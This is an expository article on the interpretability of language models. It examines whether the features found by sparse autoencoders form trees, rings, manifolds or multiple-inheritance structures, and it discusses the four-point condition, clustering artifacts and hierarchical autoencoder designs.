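# Detecting cycles, manifolds and multiple inheritance in language-model features

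## What would it mean for a model's features to form a tree, and what else could they form?

Interpretability is the study of the inner workings of trained neural networks. For language models, much of the work is finding features, which are properties of the text that a model represents internally (that a sentence is about an animal, say, or that a word names a day of the week), and arranging them so that a person can survey them. Researchers often arrange features as a tree, with broad concepts above narrow ones, but some features fit a tree badly. The days of the week form a cycle, colours vary continuously in more than one direction, and a whale belongs under both mammals and sea animals. Other fields already have tests for such misfits. Phylogenetics, which reconstructs the family trees of species, has methods for checking whether a table of distances fits a tree, and topology has methods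 for detecting holes.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, called an activation. In Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, each activation has 2,048 numbers. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a 2,048-dimensional space and measure the distance between two tokens.

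The most influential guess about how these spaces work is the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, each concept has its own direction, and an activation is a sum of a few such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. A model can represent many more concepts than it has dimensions if the directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few are active at once. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) broadened this idea in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, defining a feature as a function that maps some inputs to points in a *d*-dimensional space. The point is a single number when *d* = 1, giving the strength along one direction, and can move around a circle or over a patch of a plane when *d* = 2. A feature is therefore a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, either as one direction or as a low-dimensional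 shape.

Because the model packs many features into few dimensions, a single number in an activation rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. The standard tool for unpacking activations is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to rebuild them from simpler parts. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each non-zero number by a fixed vector and adds up the results. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the quantity that training makes small as

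‖*x* − *zD*‖² + λ*R*(*z*),

where *D* is the table of fixed vectors, the squared term is the error of the reconstruction, *R* is a penalty on lists with too many non-zero entries, and λ sets the balance between the two. The vectors in *D* make up the dictionary. Each of them is a dictionary direction, and the unit that switches it on is a latent, which "fires" when its number in *z* is above zero.

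Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature, and they often write as if it does. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, uses "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably. Questions about shape require a distinction between latents and features, because a latent is part of the autoencoder used to study the model, while a feature belongs to the model itself.

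### Two meanings of "tree"

The claim that a model's features form a tree can mean that its concepts are arranged by kind, with dog under mammal and mammal under animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, associate each concept with the set of tokens that have it. The set for "mammal", for example, includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One concept is subordinate to another if its set lies wholly inside the other's. These concepts form a tree only if each one, except the one at the top, has exactly one parent, which means that of any two concepts above it, one must be above the other.

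There is some evidence that language models follow such an order. Park and colleagues took 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet, an English database that links groups of synonyms to more general groups. They reasoned that making a text more about animals should not change the relative odds of mammals and birds, so the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "bird". The vectors in Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, largely fit this prediction. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the perpendicularity holds trivially in high-dimensional spaces, where even two random directions are nearly at right angles. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) accept the geometry but attribute it to how often words appear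 together. Words that are close in WordNet occur together more often in text, and they prove that, under mild conditions, this is enough to make the main axes of variation separate broad branches before fine ones, such as animals from plants, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. They find the pattern in Gemma 2B and also in word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on the words that appear near it, so a model can have hierarchical geometry without any mechanism devoted to hierarchy.

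"Tree" can also describe a table of distances. Roch (2012), in *Notes 6*, starts from a tree whose edges have positive lengths and attaches the items to its nodes. The distance between two items is the total length of the edges on the path between them. A table of distances that some tree reproduces is called a tree metric. The definition does not involve kinds or parents. Roch also proves that a tree metric fits only one tree. That tree is unrooted, since the distances determine its branching and edge lengths but not where a root would go.

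The numbers 1 to 4 form a tree in one sense but not the other. Placed one unit apart on a line, they form a tree with no side branches, and adding the steps along the line gives the exact distance between any two of them. The distance from 1 to 4, for example, is 1 + 1 + 1. They therefore have a perfect tree metric, but they don't form a hierarchy, since 2 is not a kind of 3 and no number stands above the rest.

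Conversely, concepts can form a tree even when the distances between their features don't fit one. Mouse and wolf are mammals, wren and eagle are birds, and each has one parent. Suppose a model places the four at the corners of a rectangle, with 2 units between mammals and birds and 1 unit between small and large animals. No tree reproduces the straight-line distances between these four points.

An ultrametric is somewhere between the two meanings. It is a table of distances in which, for any three items, the two largest distances between them are equal. Petrov and Salimov (2024), in *A note on generalized four-point inequality*, note that every ultrametric is a tree metric. Roch describes ultrametrics as corresponding essentially to rooted trees, so these distances do determine a top and a bottom. The numbers on the line fail this stricter test because the distances among 1, 2 and 3 are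 1, 1 and 2, and the two largest are not equal.

### The four-point condition

One can check whether a table of distances is a tree metric without searching through all possible trees. Any four items can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. The four-point condition requires the two largest of these three sums to be equal. MathWorld's *Four-Point Condition* requires the maximum to occur at least twice, so all three sums may be equal. Petrov and Salimov credit Buneman with the theorem that a finite set of distances is a tree metric exactly when every choice of four items meets this condition.

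A small tree shows why. Cat and dog hang from one fork, on edges of length 1 and 2. Owl and hawk hang from another fork, on edges of length 1 and 3, and an edge of length 2 joins the forks. The distance from cat to dog is 3 and from owl to hawk is 4, so this pairing gives a sum of 7, the total length of the four outer edges. Pairing cat with owl (4) and dog with hawk (7) gives 11, as does pairing cat with hawk (6) and dog with owl (5). Both of these pairings use every outer edge once and the middle edge twice, so their sums are equal and exceed the smallest sum by twice the length of the middle edge.

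The four seasons can be placed on a ring, with distance 1 between neighbours and 2 between opposites. Spring–summer plus autumn–winter is then 2, as is summer–autumn plus winter–spring, but spring–autumn plus summer–winter is 4. In a tree, the two largest sums would be equal, so no tree can produce these six distances, whatever its branching or edge lengths.

| Four items | The three sums | Two largest equal? |
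|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog, owl, hawk on the tree | 7, 11, 11 | yes |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 on a line | 2, 4, 4 | yes |
| The seasons on a ring | 2, 2, 4 | no |
| Mouse, wolf, wren, eagle on a rectangle | 2, 4, 4.47 | no |

If the distances between items obey the triangle inequality, they can fail to fit a tree only when there are at least four items. Any three items fit either a fork with three arms or a line, so a ring of seasons looks like a tree if you examine only three seasons at a time.

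Distances from a real model never satisfy an exact equality, so practical tests score how badly each set of four fails. Biologists have long had the same problem. Devadoss and Petti (2016), in *A Space of Phylogenetic Networks*, observe that most tables of distances between species are not tree metrics, because species hybridise, genes pass sideways from one lineage to another, and genes recombine or duplicate. Some of the misfit therefore reflects real evolutionary history. In a language model, too, a failure could be noise or a sign that the features form some other shape.

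### Rings, surfaces and second parents

A ring is a set of points in cyclic order around a closed curve. Engels and colleagues report finding the days of the week arranged in a ring in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To fit the week into a tree, one has to cut the ring somewhere, perhaps between Sunday and Monday, which puts two neighbouring days far apart. Finding the days in cyclic order doesn't show whether the curve between them means anything, such as whether a point between Tuesday and Wednesday represents late Tuesday.

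A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape on which the activations for one concept appear to lie. A ring can be a manifold, but many manifolds, such as a map of places, have no hole. Four towns at the corners of a square with sides of 1 give the sums 2, 2 and 2.83, so a map fails the four-point condition in the same pattern as the ring of seasons, but less severely. Bhalla and colleagues found that colours in Llama 3.1 8B lie on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface on which hue runs round in a circle. A list of vivid colours of similar lightness would sample only one band of the bowl, so it would look like a ring even though the whole surface has no hole.

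Whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition of a manifold remains an open problem, and Bhalla and colleagues concede that the term is partly convention and partly hope. A surface may also be more than one feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature separable if it splits into statistically independent parts, and give latitude and longitude as a possible example. If a town's latitude gave no information about its longitude, the map would count under their definition as two one-dimensional features that happen to occur together.

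Multiple inheritance means that a concept has two or more parents, none of which is above another. Whale, for example, comes under both mammal and sea animal. Neither parent contains the other, since dogs are mammals that do not live in the sea and sharks are sea animals that are not mammals. WordNet has many such cases, so it is not a tree. Nava and Wyart turned its nouns into one before their experiments by keeping only the parent that put each word deepest below the top. This is reasonable for testing a theory of trees, but it removes all but one parent of each word, so their results cannot show how a model represents concepts with several parents.

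These departures violate different definitions of a tree. The weekdays form a valid hierarchy, with seven children under the parent "day of the week", but the distances between them don't fit a tree. The whale violates the hierarchy because it has more than one parent, and its distances may also not fit a tree, depending on where the model places it.

### Directions, activations and joint firing

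Every test of shape needs a set of items and a way to compare them. With a sparse autoencoder attached to a language model, one can do this in three ways. One can measure the angles between the dictionary directions. One can measure the distances between the model's activations for a chosen set of words, and the choice of words then determines in advance which concept is being examined. Or one can record which latents fire together, without using geometry.

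The activations, the dictionary directions and the record of which latents fire together can suggest different shapes for the same features. For example, a model might arrange the days of the week in a ring, and an autoencoder trained on its activations might have seven latents that each fire on only one day. The dictionary directions also form a ring, because the decoder has to reconstruct each day's position. But no two of these latents ever fire on the same token, so distances based on joint firing are the same for every pair. The three sums in the four-point test are then equal for any four latents, and the distances fit a tree, specifically a star with seven arms.

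In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues picked three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature and tested which measures of similarity would sort the nine back into their groups. They could recover the groups from the probability that one latent fires given that another does, or from the couplings in an Ising model, a tool from physics that estimates the direct link between two units after allowing for all the others. They could not recover them from the angle between dictionary directions or the correlation between firing strengths. Once they had identified a group, however, they got the most faithful picture of its shape by projecting the activations onto the space spanned by its dictionary directions.

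A test on nine latents is small, and Engels and colleagues did find their weekday ring by clustering dictionary directions by angle. They argue that the penalty on firing discourages using two latents at once to mark a position on a circle, so training spreads many latents around the circle and neighbours point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues reply that latents covering adjacent but separate stretches of a shape need not have similar directions, and that a small group spanning the whole shape may be nearly perpendicular. Both can be right, for autoencoders of different size and sparsity. A ring in one of the three objects is therefore weak evidence for a ring in another.

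### Why the shape matters

If an analyst assumes separate directions where the model has a curve, the first problem is incomplete labels. On the curve that represents years, Bhalla and colleagues found that most of their autoencoders had latents for the last digit, each of which fires on one year in every ten, and others for the decade. Someone who inspected only one of the last-digit latents might label it "years ending in 7" and never learn that it belongs to a timeline.

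Steering, which means changing an activation during a run to change what the model writes, goes wrong for a related reason. If a latent covers one patch of a curved shape, adding more of its direction pushes the activation off the shape, into a region where the model's activations seldom lie. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the poor record of steering with single latents. When they instead moved activations step by step from the average activation for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

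Researchers now train autoencoders with millions of latents, but the number of latents isn't a reliable count of features if some features are manifolds, such as circles. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) examined this problem in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. If every feature is simply present or absent, one latent is enough for each, and an autoencoder with *N* latents covers the *N* most frequent features. A circle can take up many more. On a toy circle, small autoencoders kept lowering their loss slightly by tiling, which means covering the curve with more latents that are each active on a shorter stretch, and the gains stopped only after dozens of latents. Training may therefore lower the loss more by using the next latent on a common circle than on a rare new feature.

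How an autoencoder divides its latents between a manifold and rarer features depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature fall as *i*^−(1+α), and let the loss on a manifold with *n* latents fall as *n*^−β. If β is smaller than α, extra latents on the manifold keep reducing the loss for so long that too few are left for the rare features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most frequent feature was a manifold. With β well below α, an autoencoder with 100 million latents covered 3 million features. The other 97 million or so latents were all on that one manifold, so a count of latents would have overstated the number of features more than thirtyfold.

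Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real autoencoders behave like this, because nobody knows α or β for a real model. When their toy shapes also varied in distance from the centre, tiling stopped and the loss levelled off early, which would make the problem mild. Bhalla and colleagues' measurements on Llama 3.1 8B are less reassuring, because the autoencoders spread each manifold over many more latents than its dimensions require. The share of the dictionary that goes to manifolds overall is still unknown.

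## How can a method report a tree when the features do not form one?

Most procedures for building a tree return one for any input, even distances that fail the four-point condition, and the tree alone does not show how badly it fits. Some autoencoders have the same problem because they allow each latent only one parent, so they produce a hierarchy whatever the model contains. Even an ordinary dictionary can look hierarchical if it covers one curve with both wide and narrow latents.

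### Clustering the days of the week

Average-linkage clustering is a common way to turn distances into a tree. It starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the mean distance over all pairs with one member from each group. In the finished tree, the distance between two items is the distance at which their groups merged.

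Place the seven days on a ring and count steps the shorter way round, so that neighbours are 1 apart and the most distant days are 3 apart. Seven pairs tie for closest, and the result depends on which pairs the algorithm takes first. One way of breaking the ties gives these merges:

| Step | Groups merged | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Mon with Tue, Wed with Thu, Fri with Sat | 1 |
| 4 | Fri–Sat with Sun | (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 |
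| 5 | Mon–Tue with Wed–Thu | (2 + 3 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 2 |
| 6 | Mon–Thu with Fri–Sun | 28 / 12 = 2.33 |

The tree splits the days into two branches, ((Mon,Tue),(Wed,Thu)) and ((Fri,Sat),Sun). Sunday and Monday are 1 apart on the ring and Monday and Friday are 3 apart, but both pairs are 2.33 apart in the tree. The split even looks sensible, since the branches could be labelled "working week" and "long weekend".

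If the algorithm starts by pairing Sunday with Monday, it can just as well return a tree whose top division separates ((Sun,Mon),(Tue,Wed)) from ((Thu,Fri),Sat). Sunday and Monday are now 1 apart, and the misplaced distance of 2.33 is between Saturday and Sunday. Different tie-breaks give 14 trees, and in four of them the top division separates Sunday from Monday. The 14 trees are rotations and mirror images of one another, so they all fit the ring equally badly, and measures of fit can't be used to choose between them.

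Real distances seldom tie exactly, so the algorithm will return the same tree each time it runs on the same data. But tiny differences in distance decide where the cut falls, so a new set of prompts may move it. A moving cut therefore suggests that the items lie on a ring, but does not prove it, because the cut would also move if all seven days were equally far apart. In that case, though, the algorithm might pair Tuesday with Saturday, whereas on a ring every group is an unbroken run of days.

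Average linkage can also distort distances that do fit a tree, because its output is always an ultrametric. Given the numbers 1 to 4 on a line, it may merge 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, then join the pairs at a distance of 2. The output then places the numbers 2 and 3 at a distance of 2 instead of 1.

A method can also produce a tree by linking every two latents, weighting each link by how similar the latents are or how often they fire together, and keeping the maximum spanning tree, which is the heaviest set of links that connects all the latents without forming a loop. For 1,000 latents, it keeps 999 of 499,500 links. If each weekday has its own latent and the strongest links join neighbouring days, the tree keeps six of those seven links and drops the weakest, which may be only slightly weaker than the others. The week becomes a chain, with the two neighbouring days at its ends six links apart.

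A second parent disappears in the same way. The links animal–mammal, animal–sea animal, mammal–whale and sea animal–whale form a loop, so the tree must drop one of them. If sea animal–whale is the weakest by a small margin, whale appears under mammal alone. One can check for this by comparing each dropped link with the weakest link on the path the tree keeps between the same two latents. If the two are nearly equal in strength, the choice between them was close to arbitrary.

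### Autoencoders that allow one parent

When researchers fit a tree to distances they have already computed, they can check the tree against those distances. A hierarchy built into an autoencoder is harder to check because the latents adapt to the tree during training.

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train four autoencoders together as a Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoder, using activations from Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. A latent's parent is the latent in the next smaller dictionary with the most similar encoder vector, the set of weights that determines when a latent fires. They reassign parents every 5,000 training steps. Between reassignments, a penalty pushes each parent's output towards the sum of its children's outputs, and training occasionally uses that sum in place of the parent's output to reconstruct an activation.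 They assign no parent to the 20% of latents with the weakest matches, because they accept that some features don't belong in a hierarchy.

Suppose that one dictionary has latents for mammals and sea animals, and the next has one for whales. The whale latent is assigned only the more similar parent, say mammals. The 20% exemption doesn't help, because it covers only latents that resemble no parent, and the whale latent resembles two. On a sentence about whales, the sea-animal latent then fires without any of its children. The loss penalizes this mismatch, and training can reduce it by making the sea-animal latent silent on whales. The architecture could represent both links only by having two whale latents, one under each parent, but the loss discourages this by penalizing extra active latents. This whole account is an inference from the loss function, since Luo and colleagues report no test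 on concepts with two parents.

The scores reported for the trained hierarchy would mostly miss a lost parent link. On average, a parent was active 76.9% of the time when its child fired, against 66.2% for a tree made by applying the same matching rule to four separately trained autoencoders. A language model was also given text that activated each of two latents and asked whether one concept was a narrower version of the other, and it answered yes more often for the trained hierarchy. But both scores cover only the links that are in the tree. A whale latent placed under mammal would score perfectly on both, even though its link to sea animals is missing. A third score compares each parent's firing with a prediction that it fires whenever at least one of its children does. This score would count a whale sentence as an error for the sea-animal latent, but it would not distinguish that error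 from any other mismatch.

In Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the method returned a set of trees even though parents were active only 34.7% of the time when their children fired. The links could still be correct, because autoencoders are prone to absorption, in which a broad latent stops firing on cases that a narrower latent has taken over. For example, a latent for female names may not fire on "Lily" once "Lily" has its own latent. Luo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the remaining mismatches come from their method or from activations that are not hierarchical.

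A parent that always fires with its child can also be the wrong parent. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a latent in GPT-2 small that fires on time words such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". By joint firing alone, it counted as a parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it also fired weakly on those words. Another latent had no recognisable meaning but fired on about 20% of all tokens, and by the same test it was a parent of most other latents.

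Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights give a direction, to recognise the child concept. If *d*\* is the probe's direction and *d*ₚ and *d*꜀ are the dictionary directions of parent and child, the score for the pair is

min(*d*\* · *d*꜀, *d*\* · *d*ₚ).

A high score requires both latents to point towards the child concept. The time latent scored well with two children that fire on narrower groups of time words, but badly with the political child.

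Tree SAE arranges latents in layers and gives each latent either one parent in a lower layer or none. It sets a latent to zero on any token where its parent does not fire, so a child can fire only when its parent does. To encourage the reconstruction condition, it trains the lower layers to reconstruct the activation on their own, then with each higher layer added. During training, it also periodically moves latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens to parents where the accumulated error is large. The number of branches under a parent therefore depends partly on how often the parent fires and how badly the autoencoder reconstructs those tokens, so it is not a reliable count of the subtypes of the parent feature.

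If the whale latent sits under mammal, Tree SAE can still activate the mammal, whale and sea-animal latents together, so it need not lose information about the token. But its tree has no link from whale to sea animal. The gate can do more harm. If the mammal latent fails to activate on a sentence about whales, the whale latent can't activate either, even when the sea-animal latent does. As with the Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoder, whale could appear under both parents only if the tree had a duplicate whale latent.

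The Tree SAE score is the proportion of proposed parent-child pairs that are sound. Cao and colleagues sample 100 parents and count a pair as sound if both its latents are among the five whose directions best match the child's probe. Tree SAEs had far more sound pairs than the other designs, but the score does not penalise a missing second parent. The five latents could be used to look for a second parent, since for whales they might include both mammal and sea animal, but Cao and colleagues use them only to check pairs they have already proposed.

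Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build a looser, two-level hierarchy. Each top-level latent has its own small autoencoder, for example one with 16 sublatents in a four-dimensional space. The small autoencoder runs only when its top-level latent is active and uses one sublatent at a time. The design follows Park and colleagues' account of hierarchy, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector that separates corgis from other dogs. One top-level latent for marriage had sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

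In Muchane and colleagues' main experiments, 32 top-level latents can be active on the same token, so this architecture handles a concept with two parents better. For example, latents for mammal and sea animal can both fire on "whale", each with its own whale sublatent. Muchane and colleagues report that on a token from the name of the Smurfs' creator, a latent for the sound "pay" fired with a sublatent for "Pey", alongside a latent for comic books. In a smaller test on the vectors that Gemma 2 2B uses to choose output words, "python" activated two top-level latents, each with a relevant sublatent. However, the architecture does not mark sublatents under different parents as the same concept, so a diagram would show the two whale sublatents as unrelated.

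A top-level weekday latent could have seven sublatents whose directions form a ring inside the four-dimensional space, but the diagram would show them only as seven unordered children. Because only one sublatent fires at a time, the small autoencoder also could not combine two of them to represent a point between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Muchane and colleagues measure how well their autoencoder reconstructs activations, how much absorption it shows and how similar its active latents are across translations of the same sentence. It outperforms a standard autoencoder with the same number of top-level latents, but it has many more latents in total, so its better reconstruction is not evidence that the concepts form a tree. They judge the hierarchy itself from examples. None of the scores would reveal a missing parent or a lost cyclic order.

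### How a flat dictionary covers a manifold

A standard autoencoder's dictionary is a flat list of latents, with no parents or children. Any hierarchy comes from comparing the latents afterwards, so how they divide up a manifold affects what the comparison can show.

In the tidiest arrangement, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold and reconstructs every point on it to within a set error. The size of the group depends on the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which may exceed the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. One angle locates a point on a circle, but the circle occupies a plane, so Bhalla and colleagues count two latents. In practice, a circle centred on the origin needs at least three if latents cannot take negative values. Moving around the circle changes how strongly each latent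 fires.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows if the reconstruction error is small, some *k* latents span exactly the right *k*-dimensional space, and the dictionary directions are different enough that the cosine similarity of any two stays below 1/(2*k* − 1). For a circle, *k* is 2 and the limit is one third. The proof assumes an idealised encoder in place of the trained one, so it shows when a dictionary would permit capture, but not that training produces it.

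When a manifold gets more latents than it needs, they can tile it instead. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling:

- In shattering, the latents divide the manifold into patches that barely overlap. One latent, or very few, fires at each point, and a longer curve needs more latents.
- In dilution, several latents fire at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The total is often about ten times the number of dimensions that the shape occupies.

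Both forms can reconstruct activations well, so we cannot tell from a low reconstruction error which one an autoencoder has learned, or whether it has achieved capture.

To study these arrangements with a known answer, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data from 48 shapes, six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed each shape in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and made each test point by summing points from four randomly chosen shapes and adding very slight noise. They then trained autoencoders with 512 latents, varying the number active at once, *k*, from 3 to 25. For each shape, they selected the few latents that best explained it and measured how much of the shape those latents alone could reconstruct.

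They report that this measure peaked near *k* = 4. With fewer active latents, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with many more, each shape had a large redundant set, which is called dilution. Even at the peak, the latents cannot have fully captured every shape, because four active latents for four shapes is only one each, and even a circle needs two. Four shapes from this collection need about ten latents in total.

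Bhalla and colleagues place current autoencoders in the dilution regime because the ones they trained on Llama 3.1 8B used many latents for each manifold. They trained five types, with up to 65,536 latents. Across autoencoders, the dictionary directions matched poorly, but the firing patterns over any one manifold matched closely. A tree built from latents could therefore change from one autoencoder to the next even though the underlying shape stays the same, just as changing the tie-break changes where the week is cut.

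### Finding latents that belong together

If many latents cover one manifold, an analyst first has to identify which latents belong to the group. Looking for similar directions is an unreliable way to do this, and the theorem on capture even requires the directions in a group to be far from parallel.

When latents tile a curve, the result depends on how finely they divide it. Seven directions evenly spaced around a circle, one for each weekday, are 51 degrees apart. Neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62, days two steps apart −0.22, and days three steps apart −0.90, so a rule that groups latents only above 0.7 would leave all seven separate. With 24 latents, the spacing is 15 degrees and neighbours have a similarity of 0.97, so a method that links near neighbours could connect the whole circle. This may be why Engels and colleagues could find a weekday ring from directions while Bhalla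 and colleagues could not recover their groups that way.

Bhalla and colleagues' alternative uses only which latents fire. For each token, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if latent *i* fires and −1 if it does not. An Ising model gives a pattern of firing *s* the probability

*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ *s*ᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* fires in general. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ is the direct link between two latents, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent given all the others. A latent that fires on nearly everything therefore gets a large *h* and small couplings, so it does not attach itself to every group.

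After fitting the model, Bhalla and colleagues ignore the signs of the couplings and use a standard network algorithm to find groups of strongly linked latents. They then check whether each group's firing strengths vary in only a few dimensions. The couplings are positive when the latents capture a manifold and fire together, negative when they shatter it and exclude one another, and mixed when the manifold is diluted. To summarize this, they average the signs over all pairs in the group, which gives a value from −1 to 1. For seven latents that each fire on a different weekday, all 21 pairs exclude one another, so the average would be −1.

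On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes most cleanly when about 8 to 16 latents were active. In one autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that Bhalla and colleagues had not looked for, about measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. They still call the method a workaround, and they place current autoencoders in the dilution case, where mixed couplings make the groups hardest to separate.

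Even in a clean group, the couplings show only that the latents are alternatives. Seven dog breeds, each with its own latent, would exclude one another just as seven weekdays do, and their average sign would also be −1. We need the positions of the activations to tell whether the alternatives lie on a ring or in separate clusters.

### When tiles look like parents and children

Larger dictionaries can tile the same curve more finely, as Michaud and colleagues found on their toy circle with 4, 8 and 24 latents. They treat training as a problem of allocation. If feature *i* occurs with frequency *p*ᵢ and its loss with *n*ᵢ latents is *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ), the best autoencoder with *N* latents minimises

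Σ *p*ᵢ *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ), subject to Σ *n*ᵢ = *N*.

At the optimum, an extra latent must reduce the total loss by about the same amount whichever feature it is assigned to. If frequencies fall as in the simulation, but every feature's loss, not just one manifold's, falls as *n*^(−β), then the number of latents assigned to feature *i*, *n*ᵢ, is proportional to *i*^(−(1+α)/(1+β)). When β is smaller than α, the number of features discovered grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)), where *N* is the dictionary size. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger would discover only about 5.4 times as many features, and the rest of the added latents would tile features more finely.

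The derivation assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and overlapping features violate both assumptions. They suggest looking for latents whose nearest neighbours in the dictionary have a cosine similarity close to 1, a possible symptom of heavy tiling.

Latents that each cover a small part of a manifold can look like children of latents that cover larger parts. None of these sources tests this directly, but it follows from how the methods choose parents. Suppose a small dictionary covers a circle with four latents, each active on a quarter of it, and a larger dictionary covers it with eight, each active on an eighth. If the boundaries line up, each narrow latent fires only when one particular wide latent does. Its direction also has a cosine of 0.92 with that wide latent, against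 0.38 with the next closest one. A single-parent method would therefore report four parents with two children each, and the pairs would probably pass both the firing test and a test of directions.

Each eighth of the circle lies inside a quarter, so the containment is real, but the grouping is arbitrary. Rotating the four wide latents by an eighth of a circle gives every narrow latent a different sibling, although the features have not changed. After a smaller rotation, a narrow latent can overlap two wide ones, and the method has to assign it a single parent.

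This possibility affects how to interpret feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. Luo and colleagues treat splitting as direct evidence that the model has a hierarchy. Bhalla and colleagues connect it with tiling, where the dictionary divides a continuous shape into finer pieces than it needs. Both accounts can be true of different features. The first could fit punctuation marks, which divide naturally into full stops, commas and question marks, and the second could fit a range of temperatures, which has no natural dividing points.

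The evidence offered for trained hierarchies does not yet show whether the features form a tree or lie along a curve. Luo and colleagues show that activations for sibling latents lie close together, while siblings fire together no more often than in ordinary autoencoders. Cao and colleagues find that siblings in Tree SAEs fire together less than 3% of the time, and interpret this as evidence that the children are diverse. But latents covering adjacent segments of a curve would also have activations that lie close together, and would also seldom fire together.

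It would be more informative to compare siblings with the nearest latents in neighbouring families. On the circle with eight narrow latents, siblings are 45 degrees apart, and so are adjacent latents with different parents. In a real hierarchy with well-separated branches, siblings should be closer to each other than to latents from the next branch. Luo and colleagues' plots compare siblings only with a latent from a distant branch, which would lie far away whether the features form a circle or a tree.

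## What is the evidence that some language-model features lie on circles or other low-dimensional shapes?

Engels and colleagues found the ring of weekdays by searching the autoencoder dictionaries of two language models for features that need more than one dimension. Researchers have since reported lines, helices, bowls and bent loops, usually after choosing a concept and plotting its activations. They have also found that some rings follow from which words occur together in text, so it is harder to know what can be inferred about a model from a ring.

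### Irreducible features

Two unrelated one-dimensional features can fill a plane between them, so a two-dimensional plot does not establish a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if one can rotate and shift its space so that the coordinates fall into two parts, *a* and *b*, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The feature is separable, so the two parts are independent: *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*).
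- The feature is a mixture, which means that *b* is zero on some share of the inputs and never zero in the same way on the rest. On that share, the feature needs only the coordinates in *a*.

The rectangle formed by mouse, wolf, wren and eagle is separable if all four animals are equally common, because knowing that an animal is a bird gives no information about its size. Dog breed is a typical mixture if each breed has its own direction and only one breed can be active at a time. A ring is not separable, because however it is rotated, a point's horizontal position narrows its height to two values. It is not a mixture either, because no straight line passes through more than two of its points.

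Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how nearly they do. The separability index is

*S*(*f*) = min *I*(*a*; *b*),

where *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. In two dimensions, they try 1,000 angles, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle and compute *I* from the counts. A low *S* means that some rotation nearly separates the feature.

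The ε-mixture index is

*M*ε(*f*) = max P( |*v* · *f* + *c*| < ε √E[(*v* · *f* + *c*)²] ),

where the maximum is over *v* and *c*. One can picture it as laying a thin straight band across the points so as to cover as many of them as possible. The vector *v* and the number *c* set the band's direction and position. Its half-width is ε, usually 0.1, times the root-mean-square distance of the points from its centre line. *M* is the share of points inside the band, and a high share suggests a mixture. If seven equally common breeds have perpendicular directions, six of them sit at zero on the seventh's axis, so *M* is about 86%. For points spread evenly around a perfect circle, the best band lies along the edge and holds only about 22%.

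Neither index measures order. Seven tight clusters scattered at random over a plane would also have high mutual information at every rotation, because one coordinate would usually identify the cluster and so determine the other coordinate. *M* would also be low unless several clusters lay on one line. Good scores can suggest that a feature needs a plane, but someone still has to look at the plot to see whether the points form a ring.

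### The search in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity. For each group, they reconstructed many activations using only the latents in that group, and discarded tokens on which none of those latents fired. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the reconstructions. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most, and they inspected the points in planes spanned by pairs of these directions. On artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the procedure recovered both circles almost exactly.

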